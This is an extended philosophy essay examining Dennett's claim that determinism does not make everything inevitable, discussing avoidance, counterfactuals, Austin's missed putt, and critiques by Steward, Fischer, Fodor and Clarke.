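Taylor and Dennett admit that "similar" is vague, and the vagueness can affect the answer. When Betty trips Arthur, they say that her tripping him was necessary for his fall, because in any roughly similar world where he falls, she tripped him. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 1)* (2010), a blogger's summary of their paper, says it wasn't necessary, since Arthur could have fallen for other reasons. Each claim is right for a different X, the first excluding worlds with loose paving stones and the second including them. The same vagueness creates borderline cases of avoidance. If the ball was already drifting wide, it may be unclear whether you avoided it or it missed you. If it was a metre from your nose and heading straight at you, the answer is the same for any sensible X.

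Taylor and Dennett think that many worries about determinism come from confusing necessary causes with sufficient ones. Determinism makes the state of the world at dawn sufficient for the hare's escape. The hare escaped by swerving only if the swerve was necessary, meaning that the fox would have caught the hare without it. These are separate claims, and both can be true of the same chase.

### Interventions

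Scientists often test such claims by setting a variable themselves. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around this idea. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from whatever would normally determine it, and leaves the other connections in place. Ismael's *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* explains why we need the idea of intervention in addition to laws. Smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so people with bad breath are more likely to get cancer. Even if a perfectly reliable law connected the two, treating bad breath with mints wouldn't prevent any cancers.

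Ismael accepts that, given the initial conditions, the laws rule out any later intervention. She sees no conflict, because the fundamental laws describe how the whole universe develops when nothing interferes with it, not what would happen if something did. She compares this to learning how a car engine works. A rule for calculating the engine's next state from its present one would be enough for prediction, but a mechanic also has to know what the camshaft or a valve would do if its input alone changed.

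Whoever builds the model chooses how much to hold fixed. Ismael says there is no fact about what is "really" fixed and what is really variable. But she adds that once the modeler has chosen, what varies with what is objective, so avoidance doesn't seem to be just a matter of taste.

Being able to choose what to hold fixed also helps when the simple counterfactual fails. Suppose a farmer was watching the hare and would have shot the fox if the hare had not swerved. Then the hare would have survived anyway, so the simple counterfactual is false. Yet the farmer never fired, and the hare escaped by swerving. We can see this by holding fixed that he did not fire and removing only the swerve, since the fox then catches the hare.

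### Why the clockwork prey avoids nothing

The same kind of intervention works on the prey that starts at cell 6 with the predator at cell 0. If we disable the prey's sensor, it never detects the predator and stays where it is. The predator advances one cell per tick and catches it at tick 6. With the sensor working, the prey was safe at tick 5, so its escape depended on its response to the predator.

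The clockwork prey, which moves by a timer, passes the same test. Remove its two moves and it also stays at 6, where the predator catches it at tick 6. Its survival depends on its moves just as much as the sensing prey's does. But it would be strange to say that it avoided the predator, because it would have made those moves in an empty world:

| | Sensing prey | Clockwork prey |
|---|---|---|
| Chase as it happened | safe at tick 5 | safe at tick 5 |
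| Response removed | caught at tick 6 | caught at tick 6 |
| Predator removed | stays at 6 | moves to 10 anyway |

They differ only in the last row. You avoid something only if the threat of it causes you to do what saves you. Someone who happens to bend down to tie a shoelace as a baseball passes overhead is lucky, but hasn't avoided the ball.

Even this counts too much as avoidance. If a feather is floating in the path of a large, slow ball, the air in front of the ball can push the feather aside so that the ball misses it. The feather moved because of the ball and would otherwise have been hit. It escaped in a loose sense, but it didn't dodge the ball.

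Dennett's description of the baseball mentions an evolved system that responds to light, which suggests a difference between you and the feather. Light from the ball carries information, but your own muscles move your head out of the way. The system's origin seems less important, for the reason given earlier about a hare that came into existence by chance this morning. The feather doesn't count as avoiding anything because one simple fact about air pressure explains everything it does, whereas you might duck, step back or put up a hand, depending on where the ball is.

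So a system avoids an outcome when the outcome doesn't happen, it would have happened without the system's response, and the system responded because of the threat, as part of goal-directed behaviour. How much flexibility the last condition requires is a matter of degree, as it was for goals. The sensing prey meets it only in a thin sense, while the hare meets it easily. An open future isn't among these conditions, and anyone who wants to add it needs a further argument that avoidance requires it.

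### Whether the avoidance is only as-if

*Daniel Dennett's Choice* objects that Dennett adopts an intentional reading of his avoiders' behaviour because it is useful, and then puts these creatures in the place of the real choosers we take ourselves to be. If correct, this would be a serious problem for step 1. If avoiders exist only in a useful story that we tell about deterministic worlds, nothing follows about what those worlds contain, just as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories but doesn't show that a detective ever lived there.

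Dennett didn't regard the intentional stance as a fiction, at least by the time of *Real Patterns*, but others defend a fictionalist view of the mind. Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, argues that the idea of the mind as an inner world of representations is only a useful fiction. Even if this is true of the hare, and nothing inside it represents the fox, the hare still runs when there is a fox and grazes when there isn't. It still runs differently when the fox comes from a different side, and the fox would still have caught it if it had stayed still. A fictionalist can also accept every entry in the table above for the toy prey, because the table mentions only positions, a sensor and a timer.

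The usual objection to fictionalism is "cognitive collapse". According to fictionalism, talk of minds is make-believe, but making believe is something that minds do. One could object in a similar way to as-if avoidance, which seems to need a real observer to do the pretending. Toon argues that fictionalists can escape the objection, so the table is a better defence of step 1 than this objection is.

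"Harms" is harder to define without interpretation, since nothing seems to be good or bad for a glider. But the argument works without the word. Steward speaks more neutrally of "fates", such as a particular loaf colliding with a particular glider, and step 1 works equally well if the avoiders merely escape outcomes they tend to escape.

The review also objects that a thermostat can achieve something of value in a range of circumstances without "owning" the value. This is a reasonable complaint about Dennett's account of moral responsibility, but it sets too high a standard for step 1, since a hare doesn't have to endorse its values to dodge a fox.

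### Causes that do not control

Part of the resistance to step 1 may come from imagining that the past controls the hare like a puppet. In a late lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) answers this by distinguishing causation from control. He uses ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but can't correct it after letting go, while someone flying a drone can keep correcting its path.

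A drone can move left and right or up and down, and can turn, tilt and roll. Dennett calls these degrees of freedom, and says that each is an opportunity for control or a need for it. The operator needs a button or joystick for each one. Without one, that kind of movement is out of the operator's control, though it still has causes. For example, a gust of wind may tip the drone over without controlling it.

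The clockwork prey is like the thrown ball. Whatever set its timer caused both of its moves, but nothing adjusts them to the predator. The sensing prey controls its distance from the predator, though crudely, since it can move only towards its burrow and only two cells at a time. A hare, by contrast, can vary its speed and direction from one stride to the next.

On this account, the state of the world at dawn caused the hare's swerve without controlling the hare. To control it, something at dawn would have had to track the chase and make corrections, as the drone's operator does. If anything controls the hare's direction, it is the hare. All of this could be true in a deterministic world. Adding chance wouldn't improve the hare's control, because a hare whose legs sometimes twitched at random would have less of it.

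If a fox knew how the hare would respond to each of its feints, however, it could drive the hare into a corner and so come close to controlling it. In the lecture, Dennett argues that people who want to stay in control of themselves have to keep some of their thinking private, so that others can't manipulate them, and that many have inflated this into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable. The hare only needs its turns to be hard for the fox to guess, even if Laplace's imaginary intellect could have worked them out in advance. This also qualifies what Dennett said about lightning, since an avoider does best when it can predict threats and is unpredictable to them.

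### Machines that compare options

Drescher distinguishes two kinds of machine that can avoid things, a distinction Dennett adopted. A situation-action machine has a list of rules of the form "in situation S, do A", with no information about why A is a good idea. A choice machine predicts the result of each action it could take, then picks the action whose expected result it rates highest.

The sensing prey is a situation-action machine with a single rule, which sends it straight into a predator that starts at 9 and moves to 8. Suppose we add a second burrow at cell 2. The rule still sends the prey to the right, so the new burrow doesn't help. Now give the prey a small model of its world, and let it try out each move in the model before making one:

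| Possible move | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Right to 8 | lands on the predator at once |
| Stay at 6 | predator is in the next cell after its next move |
| Left to 4 | can reach the burrow at 2 on the next tick |

It goes left and survives, even though nobody gave it a rule for predators that start at 9. It would also cope if we moved a burrow or added a wall, as long as the model included the change. The extra work takes time, so a simple reflex may still be better when a baseball is already close.

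Drescher's example is an agent in a computer-generated world, with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program determines everything that happens there, and Drescher says there are no degrees of freedom about it, meaning that only one history is possible. When Dennett discusses the drone, he uses the phrase for the number of ways something can move. The agent calculates that going one way would get it the fruit and going the other would make it fall, so it goes for the fruit. Drescher compares the objection that it can't really be choosing, because the result was already determined, to saying that a computer can't really be adding a list of numbers because the total was already determined. An agent that accepted the objection and did nothing in particular would get less fruit than one that acted on its calculations.

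Drescher's agent also resolves what is left of Conrad's puzzle, which is how the agent can respond to a fall that never happens and so can't have any effects. The agent's calculation about the fall keeps it from walking off the cliff, and that calculation is an ordinary event in the running of the program.

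## From avoided to avoidable: whether determinism makes everything inevitable

The fall that Drescher's agent avoids never happens, and neither does the hare's capture. This is a problem for the later steps of Dennett's argument, because someone who believes that determinism makes everything inevitable means everything that happens. She thinks the hare's escape was inevitable, but she never thought its capture was, since it didn't occur.

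Whether Dennett's conclusion follows depends, according to Steward, on how one fills in the steps.

### Two readings of the argument

On the simplest reading, avoided outcomes are the counterexamples to "everything is inevitable", because they are avoidable. "Everything" then has to include events that never happen, and some philosophers would object because they doubt that we can generalise about things that don't exist. Steward points out that even if we allow such generalisations, the conclusion is too weak to be worth stating. It is only that some things that did not happen were not inevitable, and every incompatibilist already agrees with that.

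Steward finds a better argument by treating avoidance as evidence about what did happen. If the hare avoided capture, then presumably capture could have happened. And if capture could have happened instead, the escape was not inevitable. Written out in full, with lines 4 and 6 as her additions, the argument is:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So some deterministic worlds contain avoided outcomes.
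3. Every avoided outcome is avoidable.
4. Whatever is avoidable could have come about.
5. So in some deterministic worlds, some avoided outcomes could have come about.
6. Where an avoided outcome could have come about, not everything that happens is inevitable.
7. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything that happens is inevitable, and determinism does not imply inevitability.

This conclusion contradicts what incompatibilists believe. But line 5 also looks self-contradictory, because in a deterministic world exactly one future is physically possible, and the avoided outcome is not part of it.

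### Narrow and broad possibility

Dennett responds that "could have" depends on which worlds we compare. Something could have happened if it happens in at least one world in a chosen set X. He used the same device for counterfactuals. On the narrow method, X contains only worlds that share our laws and match ours exactly at some earlier moment. If determinism is true, the only such world is our own. On the broad method, X also contains worlds that were slightly different at that moment.

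The chase between the predator and the sensing prey illustrates both. In the actual chase, the predator starts at 0 and the prey escapes.

| Method | Starts we compare | Could the predator have caught the prey? | Was the escape inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | predator at 0 | no | yes |
| Broad | predator anywhere from 0 to 5 | yes, from 5 | no |

Steward's main objection concerns the last column. An outcome is inevitable, roughly, if nothing else could have happened, so if "could" has a narrow and a broad sense, "inevitable" does too. Line 5 is true only in the broad sense, so at most it follows that determinism does not imply broad inevitability. Determinism plainly does imply narrow inevitability. Dennett has Conrad insist that there must be *some* sense in which everything in a deterministic world is inevitable, and then challenges him to say what it is. Steward thinks this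 is easy to answer, because if exactly one future is physically possible, every other future is physically impossible.

The broad method also has an awkward result for skilful avoiders, because the better an avoider is, the further we have to look for a world in which it fails. The sensing prey escapes from every start between 0 and 4. If X contained only the starts closest to the actual one, say 0 to 2, the predator would never catch it, and line 4 would imply that capture had not been avoidable.

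Dennett could deal with this by including worlds in which the prey's sensor is broken, since the predator then catches the prey even from 0. But if X includes those worlds, "it could have been caught" means little more than that it would have been caught without its response. Incompatibilists can accept that without changing their position.

### Inevitable for whom

Dennett hoped to rule out the narrow sense by appealing to the word's etymology. "Inevitable" means "unavoidable", so he thought we should ask who is unable to avoid the outcome. It can't be the universe, which isn't an agent and has no interest in avoiding anything. It can't be everybody either, because even in deterministic worlds some avoiders are better than others.

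The two toy prey give Dennett some support. When the predator starts at 3, it catches the clockwork prey, but the sensing prey gets away. The threat is avoidable only for the sensing prey, and determinism does not remove that difference. People often use "inevitable" this way. Someone who asks whether a flood was inevitable usually wants to know whether a better dam would have stopped it.

Steward replies that a word's current meaning can differ from its etymology. "Impossible" derives from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we call states of affairs impossible without asking who is unable to do what. Similarly, "inevitable" can mean simply that things were bound to go as they did. She is right, and Dennett would gain little if she were wrong, because an incompatibilist could express the same worry by saying "bound to happen" instead of "inevitable".

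Basumatary (2023) defends Dennett in *Does Determinism imply Inevitability?* (*Journal of the Indian Council of Philosophical Research*), arguing that inevitability belongs to the design level of a system, not its physical level. In Life, this seems to mean that we can ask whether a glider's destruction was inevitable, but that the question doesn't apply to single cells, which don't avoid anything.

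This doesn't get rid of narrow inevitability, because the states of the cells determine where the gliders are. If only one history of the cells is possible, only one history of the gliders is possible too. But the proposal does suggest a less arbitrary way of choosing X. "A glider is approaching from the left" is true of a vast number of different grids, with different futures. X could contain all the grids that fit the design-level description. This is still the broad method, and someone who knows the actual grid can still ask what could have happened from that one.

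Basumatary also follows Dennett in holding that natural selection has made fewer events inevitable over time by giving people the ability to avoid more of them. This makes most sense as a claim about kinds of event. For most of history people had no reliable way to avoid smallpox, until vaccination gave them one. That change mattered, and it could have happened in a deterministic world. But it doesn't imply that any particular person who died of smallpox could have escaped it if everything had been exactly as it was.

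### Austin's missed putt

Dennett needs some reason to prefer the broad sense, and he finds it in a footnote by J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of language. Austin imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if conditions had been different. He also does not mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try.

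For Taylor and Dennett, Austin could have holed the putt if he holes it in at least one world in X, a set of possible worlds. If Austin is a hopeless golfer, X should exclude worlds in which years of lessons have made him a champion, because his success there doesn't mean he could have holed this putt. But Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to limit X to worlds identical to ours in the moments before the putt.

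Taylor and Dennett think Austin's footnote supports them, because it says that further experiments might confirm that he could have made the putt. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), the second part of the blogger's summary, explains that any further putt takes place in slightly different conditions, so it would be no evidence at all if only the exact conditions counted. Taylor and Dennett make the same point with two chess programs that follow fixed algorithms but use a pseudo-random number generator, so that they can play a long series of different games. We learn what each program is capable of by looking at the whole series.

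Dennett applied this to abilities in general. A steamship travelling at 20 knots may be able to do 25, though it does 20 with everything exactly as it is. Miessler's *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will* quotes part of Dennett's dispute with the American writer Sam Harris. Harris had written that to call murderers free is to say they could have resisted the impulse to kill with the whole universe, including their brains, in the same state. Dennett answered that free will is a kind of ability, and that nobody can assess an ability by "replaying the tape". His example was a car going at 60 miles an hour, which may well be able to go at 80, though the driver would have to press harder on the accelerator.

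In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett concluded that serious investigators never ask whether the same thing would happen again in exactly the same circumstances, and that the answer couldn't satisfy anyone's curiosity. He left it to his opponents to explain why "real" possibility should be defined so narrowly, or why anyone should care about possibility in that sense.

Dennett is right about how people investigate abilities. In a deterministic world, an exact replay of the missed putt ends in another miss whether the golfer is a champion or a beginner, so it reveals nothing about skill. But that is because the world is deterministic, not because it is a mistake to ask what would happen in an exact replay. If the world were chancy and someone could run the same putt a hundred times from exactly the same state, Austin might hole it ninety times, which would be very interesting to know. Scientists don't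 run exact replays because they can't, so their practice doesn't settle whether a person who wonders what she could have done also wants to know something that no experiment can tell her.

### Fischer's branching paths

John Martin Fischer thinks she does. Like Dennett, he believes people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world. In his review of the book, Fischer (2003) agrees that broad possibility is often the right notion for science, partly because we never know every detail of the past. But he denies that it is the right one for freedom.

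Fischer says that when we think of several options as open to us, we picture paths branching off from a single fixed past, under fixed laws of nature. A benefit on some path gives us a reason to act only if we can "get there from here". Someone choosing a job, for example, has no reason to consider one she could take only if she had trained as a doctor ten years ago. On Fischer's picture, an option that requires even a tiny difference in the past is equally out of reach. If determinism is true, only one path extends the actual past without breaking a law of nature, so we never have more than one option.

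A compatibilist who wants to keep several options has to reject this picture. Either each option has its own past, which Fischer finds "as unintuitive as it is unlovely", or the laws depend partly on what we do, which he finds bizarre.

Fischer and Dennett continued the argument in *Metaphilosophy* in 2005. Ackermans describes the exchange in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument* (2017). Fischer turned his picture into the principle that an agent has the power to do something only if doing it could extend the actual past, holding the laws fixed. In *Natural Freedom*, Dennett accepted that some definable kinds of free will are incompatible with determinism, but held that they don't matter. He thought it hopeless to refute every version of the incompatibilists' argument. He said that he and Taylor had dealt with one version, and that incompatibilists had to show that the two of them had left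 out something important. He also objected that Fischer's principle took the past as given "down to the last electron", and that nobody had given a reason for doing so.

But Fischer had given a reason, which was how our options look to us when we make up our minds. Dennett would have done better to explain this differently, and Ackermans tries to do it for him. Ackermans argues that when we deliberate, we hold fixed the past as we know it, and we know very little of it. Many complete histories of the world fit what the job-seeker knows, and she accepts the post in some and turns it down in others. So the paths do branch from the past as she knows it, even if the full past allows only one of them.

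This plausibly explains why the future seems open, but it can't show by itself that someone is able to take each path. If a lock has jammed without anyone noticing, walking out of the room fits everything that anyone knows, even though the people inside can't do it.

Who has the burden of proof depends on who is trying to prove what. An incompatibilist who says that freedom requires narrow possibility must argue for that claim. In the argument from avoidance, however, Dennett is the one trying to prove something, namely that determinism does not imply inevitability. If there is a clear sense in which it does, he needs to show that we can ignore that sense.

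*Dennett on Freedom* (Mele 2005), in the same issue of the journal, discussed avoidance and avoidability, though its main subject was whether a person's history affects her autonomy. Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, had imagined two women, Ann and Beth, who are psychologically alike except that a neuroscientist induced some of Beth's most important mental states. Dennett replied that such thought experiments depend on a dubious appeal to mere logical possibility. So he wanted a range of possibilities wide enough to include a slightly luckier putt but too narrow to include Beth. That may be the right range, but incompatibilists can fairly ask why Dennett may dismiss remote possibilities as irrelevant to freedom if they may not dismiss near ones.

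### The Consequence Argument

Taylor and Dennett had dealt with van Inwagen's version, which Fischer calls the Basic Argument and most philosophers know as the Consequence Argument. According to this argument, if determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together imply everything we do. Neither the remote past nor the laws are up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either.

If determinism is true and the hare had sat still, either the past or the laws would have been different. Taylor and Dennett think it is a simple mistake in logic to conclude that a hare with the power to sit still would also have had the absurd power to make the past or the laws different. On their account, you cause something only if, in nearby worlds, it doesn't happen without your action. The past could have been different in countless ways with the hare still running, so sitting still would not have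 caused a different past. The power to sit still therefore doesn't bring any power over the past.

Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, repairs the argument so that it no longer needs this step. His version never claims that a power to do one thing gives anyone a power to do another. It considers only what would be true if someone used a power they already had. Applied to the hare, it goes like this:

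1. The remote past and the laws together imply that the hare runs.
2. So if the hare doesn't run, either the past or the laws are different.
3. Suppose the hare can do something such that, if it did it, it would not run.
4. Then it can do something such that, if it did it, either the past or the laws would be different.
5. But it can't do anything such that, if it did it, the remote past might be different.
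6. So it can do something such that, if it did it, the laws would be different.
7. But it can't do anything like that either.
8. So the supposition in line 3 is false, and the hare can't do anything but run.

Since this works even on Taylor and Dennett's account of causing, a compatibilist has to reject line 5 or line 7. Gustafsson supports line 5 by pointing out that we try to keep the remote past the same when we evaluate counterfactuals. His main support for line 7 is that it is implausible that anyone can control the laws of nature.

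Compatibilists can reply in two ways, which match the two ways of imagining that you hadn't ducked the baseball. If we suppose a small miracle just before the hare decides, as Lewis did, then line 7 is false, because something our laws forbid would have happened. If we keep the laws and let the past differ, as in Drescher's example of the raised hand, then line 5 is false. Neither reply gives the hare strange powers, because the miracle or the different past would have come before the hare sat still and so would not have been an effect of sitting still.

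Both replies are respectable, but they are substantial claims about what would have been true if someone had acted differently, and Dennett's lesson in elementary logic establishes neither.

### Steward on what "could" means

Steward agrees with Dennett that Austin could have holed the putt and that the narrow method is the wrong way to decide the matter, but she thinks Dennett is mistaken about what such claims mean. Suppose a driver regrets turning right at a junction and says, "I could have turned left." To check this, the driver thinks back and remembers that no sign forbade it and nobody was holding a gun to her head. She is considering the actual situation, not other possible worlds.

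Surveying possible worlds is more useful for deciding what *would* have happened. If a duck quacked while Austin was putting, we can consider the nearby worlds in which it stayed quiet.

| Worlds with a quiet duck in which Austin holes the putt | What we can conclude |
|---|---|
| all of them | he would have holed it |
| most of them | he would very likely have holed it |
| a few of them | he might have holed it |

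None of these conclusions is the same as "he could have holed it". Someone with no skill at golf might have holed it by luck, and a good golfer could have holed it even if he probably wouldn't have. Perhaps the quack somehow made him want to try the putt. Asking what Austin *could* have done in the other worlds doesn't help either, because we would have to survey yet more worlds to answer that, and so on without end.

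In Steward's own view, "could" ascribes an ability that the person actually had. Austin was a good golfer on form, with a short putt in light winds, so he had an ability that made success likely, and he still had it when he missed. If we add "if the duck hadn't quacked", we specify the circumstances in which that ability would probably have led to success, but he had the ability in the actual world.

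Dennett would concede that Austin couldn't have holed the putt given conditions exactly as they were. Steward refuses to concede even this. If someone asks whether a high jumper could have won, given that he had a thigh strain, "given" draws attention to a relevant fact. If it draws attention to all the facts about Austin's putt, the answer is still that he could have holed it. The only other way to read "given" is as "if", which makes the question whether Austin would have holed the putt if things had been exactly as they were. That makes no sense as a question about what would have happened otherwise, and amounts to asking whether he holed it.

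Steward then returns to the argument from avoidance. Without Dennett's two senses of "could", she thinks line 5 contradicts his definition of determinism. So line 1 or line 4 must be rejected, and either Life patterns avoid nothing or what they avoid could never have happened.

She is much more confident about our own world. She argues that we can't sensibly stop believing that things could have gone differently, and that determinism as Dennett defines it conflicts with that belief. We would therefore need a very good reason to think determinism might be true.

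### Whether a compatibilist can accept Steward's account

A compatibilist can accept most of Steward's account, because its description of Austin's ability doesn't mention an open future. Suppose Austin holes 95 of every 100 short putts. In a deterministic world, each putt starts from a slightly different state, and 95 of those states lead to the ball dropping in. His training and eyesight are the same for all 100 putts, so on Steward's account he could have holed the five he missed.

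The same is true of a fox that loses a hare. If it has the speed and skill to catch most hares in such conditions, it could have caught this one, and we can naturally add that the hare's capture could have come about. In that sense, line 5 doesn't contradict determinism. It contradicts determinism only if "could have come about" means "was physically possible given the exact state of the world", and Steward has just argued that our everyday claims about abilities don't mean that.

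Steward might object that in a deterministic world Austin's ability did not make success likely, since the complete state of the world before the putt guaranteed a miss. Success was likely only relative to a rough description that mentions his form, the short distance and the light winds. But Steward herself uses that description, and if she measured his chances against the complete state of the world, she would be returning to the narrow question she rejected. Rough descriptions bring back something like Dennett's set X, since many worlds fit them, so her account is probably closer to Dennett's than she thinks.

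It also covers less than her verdict requires, because it is about abilities, and she admits that she says very little about opportunities. When a glider in Life narrowly misses a stationary pattern, perhaps nothing on the grid has the ability to make them collide. To say whether the collision could have happened, we need an account of possibility for events in general. If we use the one in Dennett's definition of determinism, the collision could not have happened, as Steward says.

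Even this depends on Dennett's definition of determinism. The standard definition is about what the laws and a complete description of the world entail, and doesn't mention which futures are possible. Line 5 contradicts it only if we add a premise such as Fischer's principle about the fixed past.

If a compatibilist accepts Steward's choice, the better option is to keep line 1 and give up the narrow version of line 4. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) describe a similar choice about free will. Some compatibilists, including Dennett in 1984, have denied that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise. Others accept the requirement but interpret it as a claim about what the person would have done if something had been different. Sekatskaya and Schurz consider the denial rather radical because it comes suspiciously close to denying free will outright.

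Giving up the narrow version of line 4 is much less drastic. The fox would still have caught the hare if the hare hadn't run, and the hare still ran because of the fox. But the compatibilist can no longer argue from these facts to Dennett's conclusion about inevitability.

Steward's claim about our own world is harder to accept. Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is deterministic, and it would be surprising if golfers' use of the word "could" gave us a reason to doubt it. If physicists established Bohm's theory, golfers would still say that they could have holed short putts they missed, with the same evidence they have now. That suggests such remarks never implied that the future was open.

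### Whether the dispute is only about words

Jerry Fodor, who reviewed *Freedom Evolves* in the London Review of Books, thought that Dennett had changed the subject. He picked out a passage about hard determinists, who accept determinism and therefore deny that anyone has free will. Dennett suggests there that they may come to believe in something rather like free will, and that this view is perhaps "only terminologically different" from his own. Fodor replied that if Dennett's freedom is what a hard determinist calls being determined, the hard determinist could equally well claim to have won. He accused Dennett of "bait and switch", advertising one thing and selling another.

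Fodor also objected to Dennett's talk of perspectives. Dennett wrote that nothing ever changes from a timeless point of view, while from an agent's point of view things change and agents change in response. Fodor argued that, at most, this makes freedom as seen from one perspective compatible with determinism as seen from another. He wanted to know whether people are free regardless of perspective. Eve was traditionally held to be free in this way when she bit the apple, so free that even God couldn't tell what she would do.

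This criticism is less damaging to avoidance than to freedom. From every perspective, the sensing prey escapes from a predator starting at 3 and the clockwork prey doesn't. But Fodor's charge of bait and switch fits Dennett's use of "inevitable". People who worry that everything is inevitable usually have the narrow sense in mind, and he reassures them about the broad one.

A good way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word. Without "inevitable", Dennett, Steward and Fodor can all agree that in a deterministic world the exact past and the laws allow only one future, and that the fox would have caught the hare if the hare had stayed where it was. The remaining disagreement about Life is mostly about word choice, as Steward described it.

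Philosophers still disagree about whether it matters, for people, that only one future is possible. Derk Pereboom's *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* argues that it matters for blame. In his example, scientists manipulate a man so that he is certain to commit a crime, while he still meets every condition that compatibilists set for being responsible. If he doesn't deserve blame, Pereboom argues, neither does someone whose crime results from ordinary causes that were equally beyond his control. To answer this, Dennett would need an argument about what people deserve, which a definition of "inevitable" can't supply.

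Nobody blames the hare, so the remaining question is whether it acts at all. Fodor had no doubt that agents act on their beliefs and desires, and thought they would do so whether or not determinism was true.

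## Whether acting requires an open future

Steward doubts that animals could act in a deterministic world. The hare's legs would move and the fox would miss, but in her view neither animal would be doing anything. She calls this position agency incompatibilism and defends it in her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). In her 2006 paper, she accepted Dennett's deterministic avoiders for the sake of argument. But if agency incompatibilism is true, and avoiding something is a way of acting, there can't be any deterministic avoiders.

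Incompatibilists usually argue that it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not have avoided. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, argues instead that only an agent can be responsible for anything, so if determinism rules out agents, it rules out responsibility too. Since her argument about agency doesn't involve blame, it applies to animals such as hares as well as to people.

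### Settling a matter

Steward's word for what an agent does in acting is "settling". A matter is a question with two possible answers, such as whether the hare will pass to the left of a thorn bush. It stays open as long as both answers are still possible, and whatever leaves only one of them possible settles it. Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs the book's main argument roughly like this:

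1. Whenever something acts, some matter is up to it at that time.
2. A matter is up to it then only if it settles that matter by acting.
3. Nothing can settle a matter at a time if something earlier has already settled it.
4. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled every matter.
5. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

Clarke also suggests a more exact definition that he thinks Steward might accept. Let p be the statement that the hare passes to the left of the bush. An action at time t settles whether p is true if:

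- given the laws of nature, the action guarantees that p is true or guarantees that it is false;
- given the laws, nothing before t guarantees either.

A swerve to the left at noon could meet the first condition in any world, but in a deterministic world it can't meet the second, because the state of the world at dawn already guaranteed p.

Steward accepts that an unstable atom settles a matter when it emits a particle at random, but settling something isn't enough to make a thing an agent. An agent also needs what medieval philosophers called a two-way power, the power to do something or not to do it. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she contrasts this with the one-way power of oxygen and water to rust iron. The iron has to rust when the three come together, but someone who can raise her arm can also leave it where it is under exactly the same conditions.

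One objection is that a hare with a fox a few feet away may be unable to do anything but run. Steward accepts this, but she requires that whenever an animal acts, there is some description of what it does under which it could have refrained. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it, but it can still vary its route and the timing of its pounce. Similarly, the hare may have been bound to run, but if its running was an action, it was not bound to swerve exactly how and when it did.

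These alternatives can seem too trivial to matter, since someone who runs into a burning house to save her children deserves no more credit for having been able to use the back door. Steward replies that the alternatives matter because the agent would have contributed nothing if something earlier had already settled every detail of the movement, not because they justify praise or blame. This reply depends on step 2, which says that contributing means settling something that was open.

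### Which animals are agents

Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, gives four marks of an agent:

- It can move at least some parts of something we think of as its body.
- It has some form of subjectivity, or point of view.
- It has at least some simple mental states, such as wanting, trying or perceiving.
- It settles matters about how its body moves, so nothing beforehand necessitates its actions.

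According to Clarke, Steward's book counts cows and spiders as agents, and perhaps earthworms. They need only the simple states on the list, so she can leave open whether any of them has beliefs. She excludes the paramecium, a single-celled creature that looks purposeful under a microscope. She thinks that once we learn that a few simple equations govern its movements, there is nothing left for a "paramecium-self" to do. She doesn't think the concept of an agent rules out artificial agents.

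Some of her other examples may not meet the standard that rules out the paramecium. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes a *Portia* spider that failed to lure another spider out of its web, disappeared for about an hour, and then swung in on a thread from a rock above. She takes this to show that *Portia* chooses its means on the spot. But the experiments mentioned earlier found that *Portia* picks its detours by a simple rule about horizontal lines. If simple equations disqualify the paramecium, that rule counts against the spider, at least in its choice of route.

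Steward accepts part of Dennett's account of the intentional stance, agreeing that people explain animals' behaviour differently from the movements of stones. She thinks they start very young. In one experiment she describes, twelve-month-old infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took the straight path, which suggests that the unnecessary jump surprised them. To be surprised, they had to see the circle as having a goal, but they didn't have to attribute beliefs to it. Steward thinks the full intentional stance, which includes beliefs and intentions, develops later and that we need it mainly for dealing with other people.

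Steward denies that calling animals agents is only a useful device. By 1991 Dennett no longer treated goals as only a useful device either, but he thought a real pattern in an animal's behaviour was enough for it to have them. For Steward, the pattern is evidence that the animal has a two-way power, and a creature without that power would only seem to act, however well we could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance.

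The experiments with infants support Steward's first three marks much better than the fourth. The infants expected the circle to take the direct route, so they expected its goal and surroundings to determine roughly what it would do. The experiments didn't test whether the infants thought it could have done something else in exactly the same conditions. Steward cites research by Shaun Nichols that bears more directly on this, and reads it as suggesting that people attribute two-way powers to agents but not to objects. She admits that the way he frames the question makes the results hard to interpret.

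She also appeals to weakness of will. We easily understand how someone could have excellent reasons to do something, want to do it, and still not do it. This shows that we don't think reasons and wishes always lead to action. But tiredness or distraction could explain the failure, and both could occur in a deterministic world too.

### Two kinds of settling

Clarke accepts that cows and spiders are agents and grants, for the sake of discussion, that agents settle things. But he objects that "settle" can mean more than one thing. Steward concedes that, in a row of four dominoes, the fall of the third might settle whether the fourth falls, even though the fall of the first had already determined it. But she denies that the third domino settles this *at a time*, because whether the fourth would fall was no longer open by then.

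Clarke answers with an example from his own thinking. He reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to people who know the subject, and then makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He thereby settles what he believes, which had been open in the sense that he had not yet made up his mind. If determinism is true, the distant past had already settled it in a different sense, by guaranteeing that he would reach this conclusion at this moment. The two kinds of settling are compatible.

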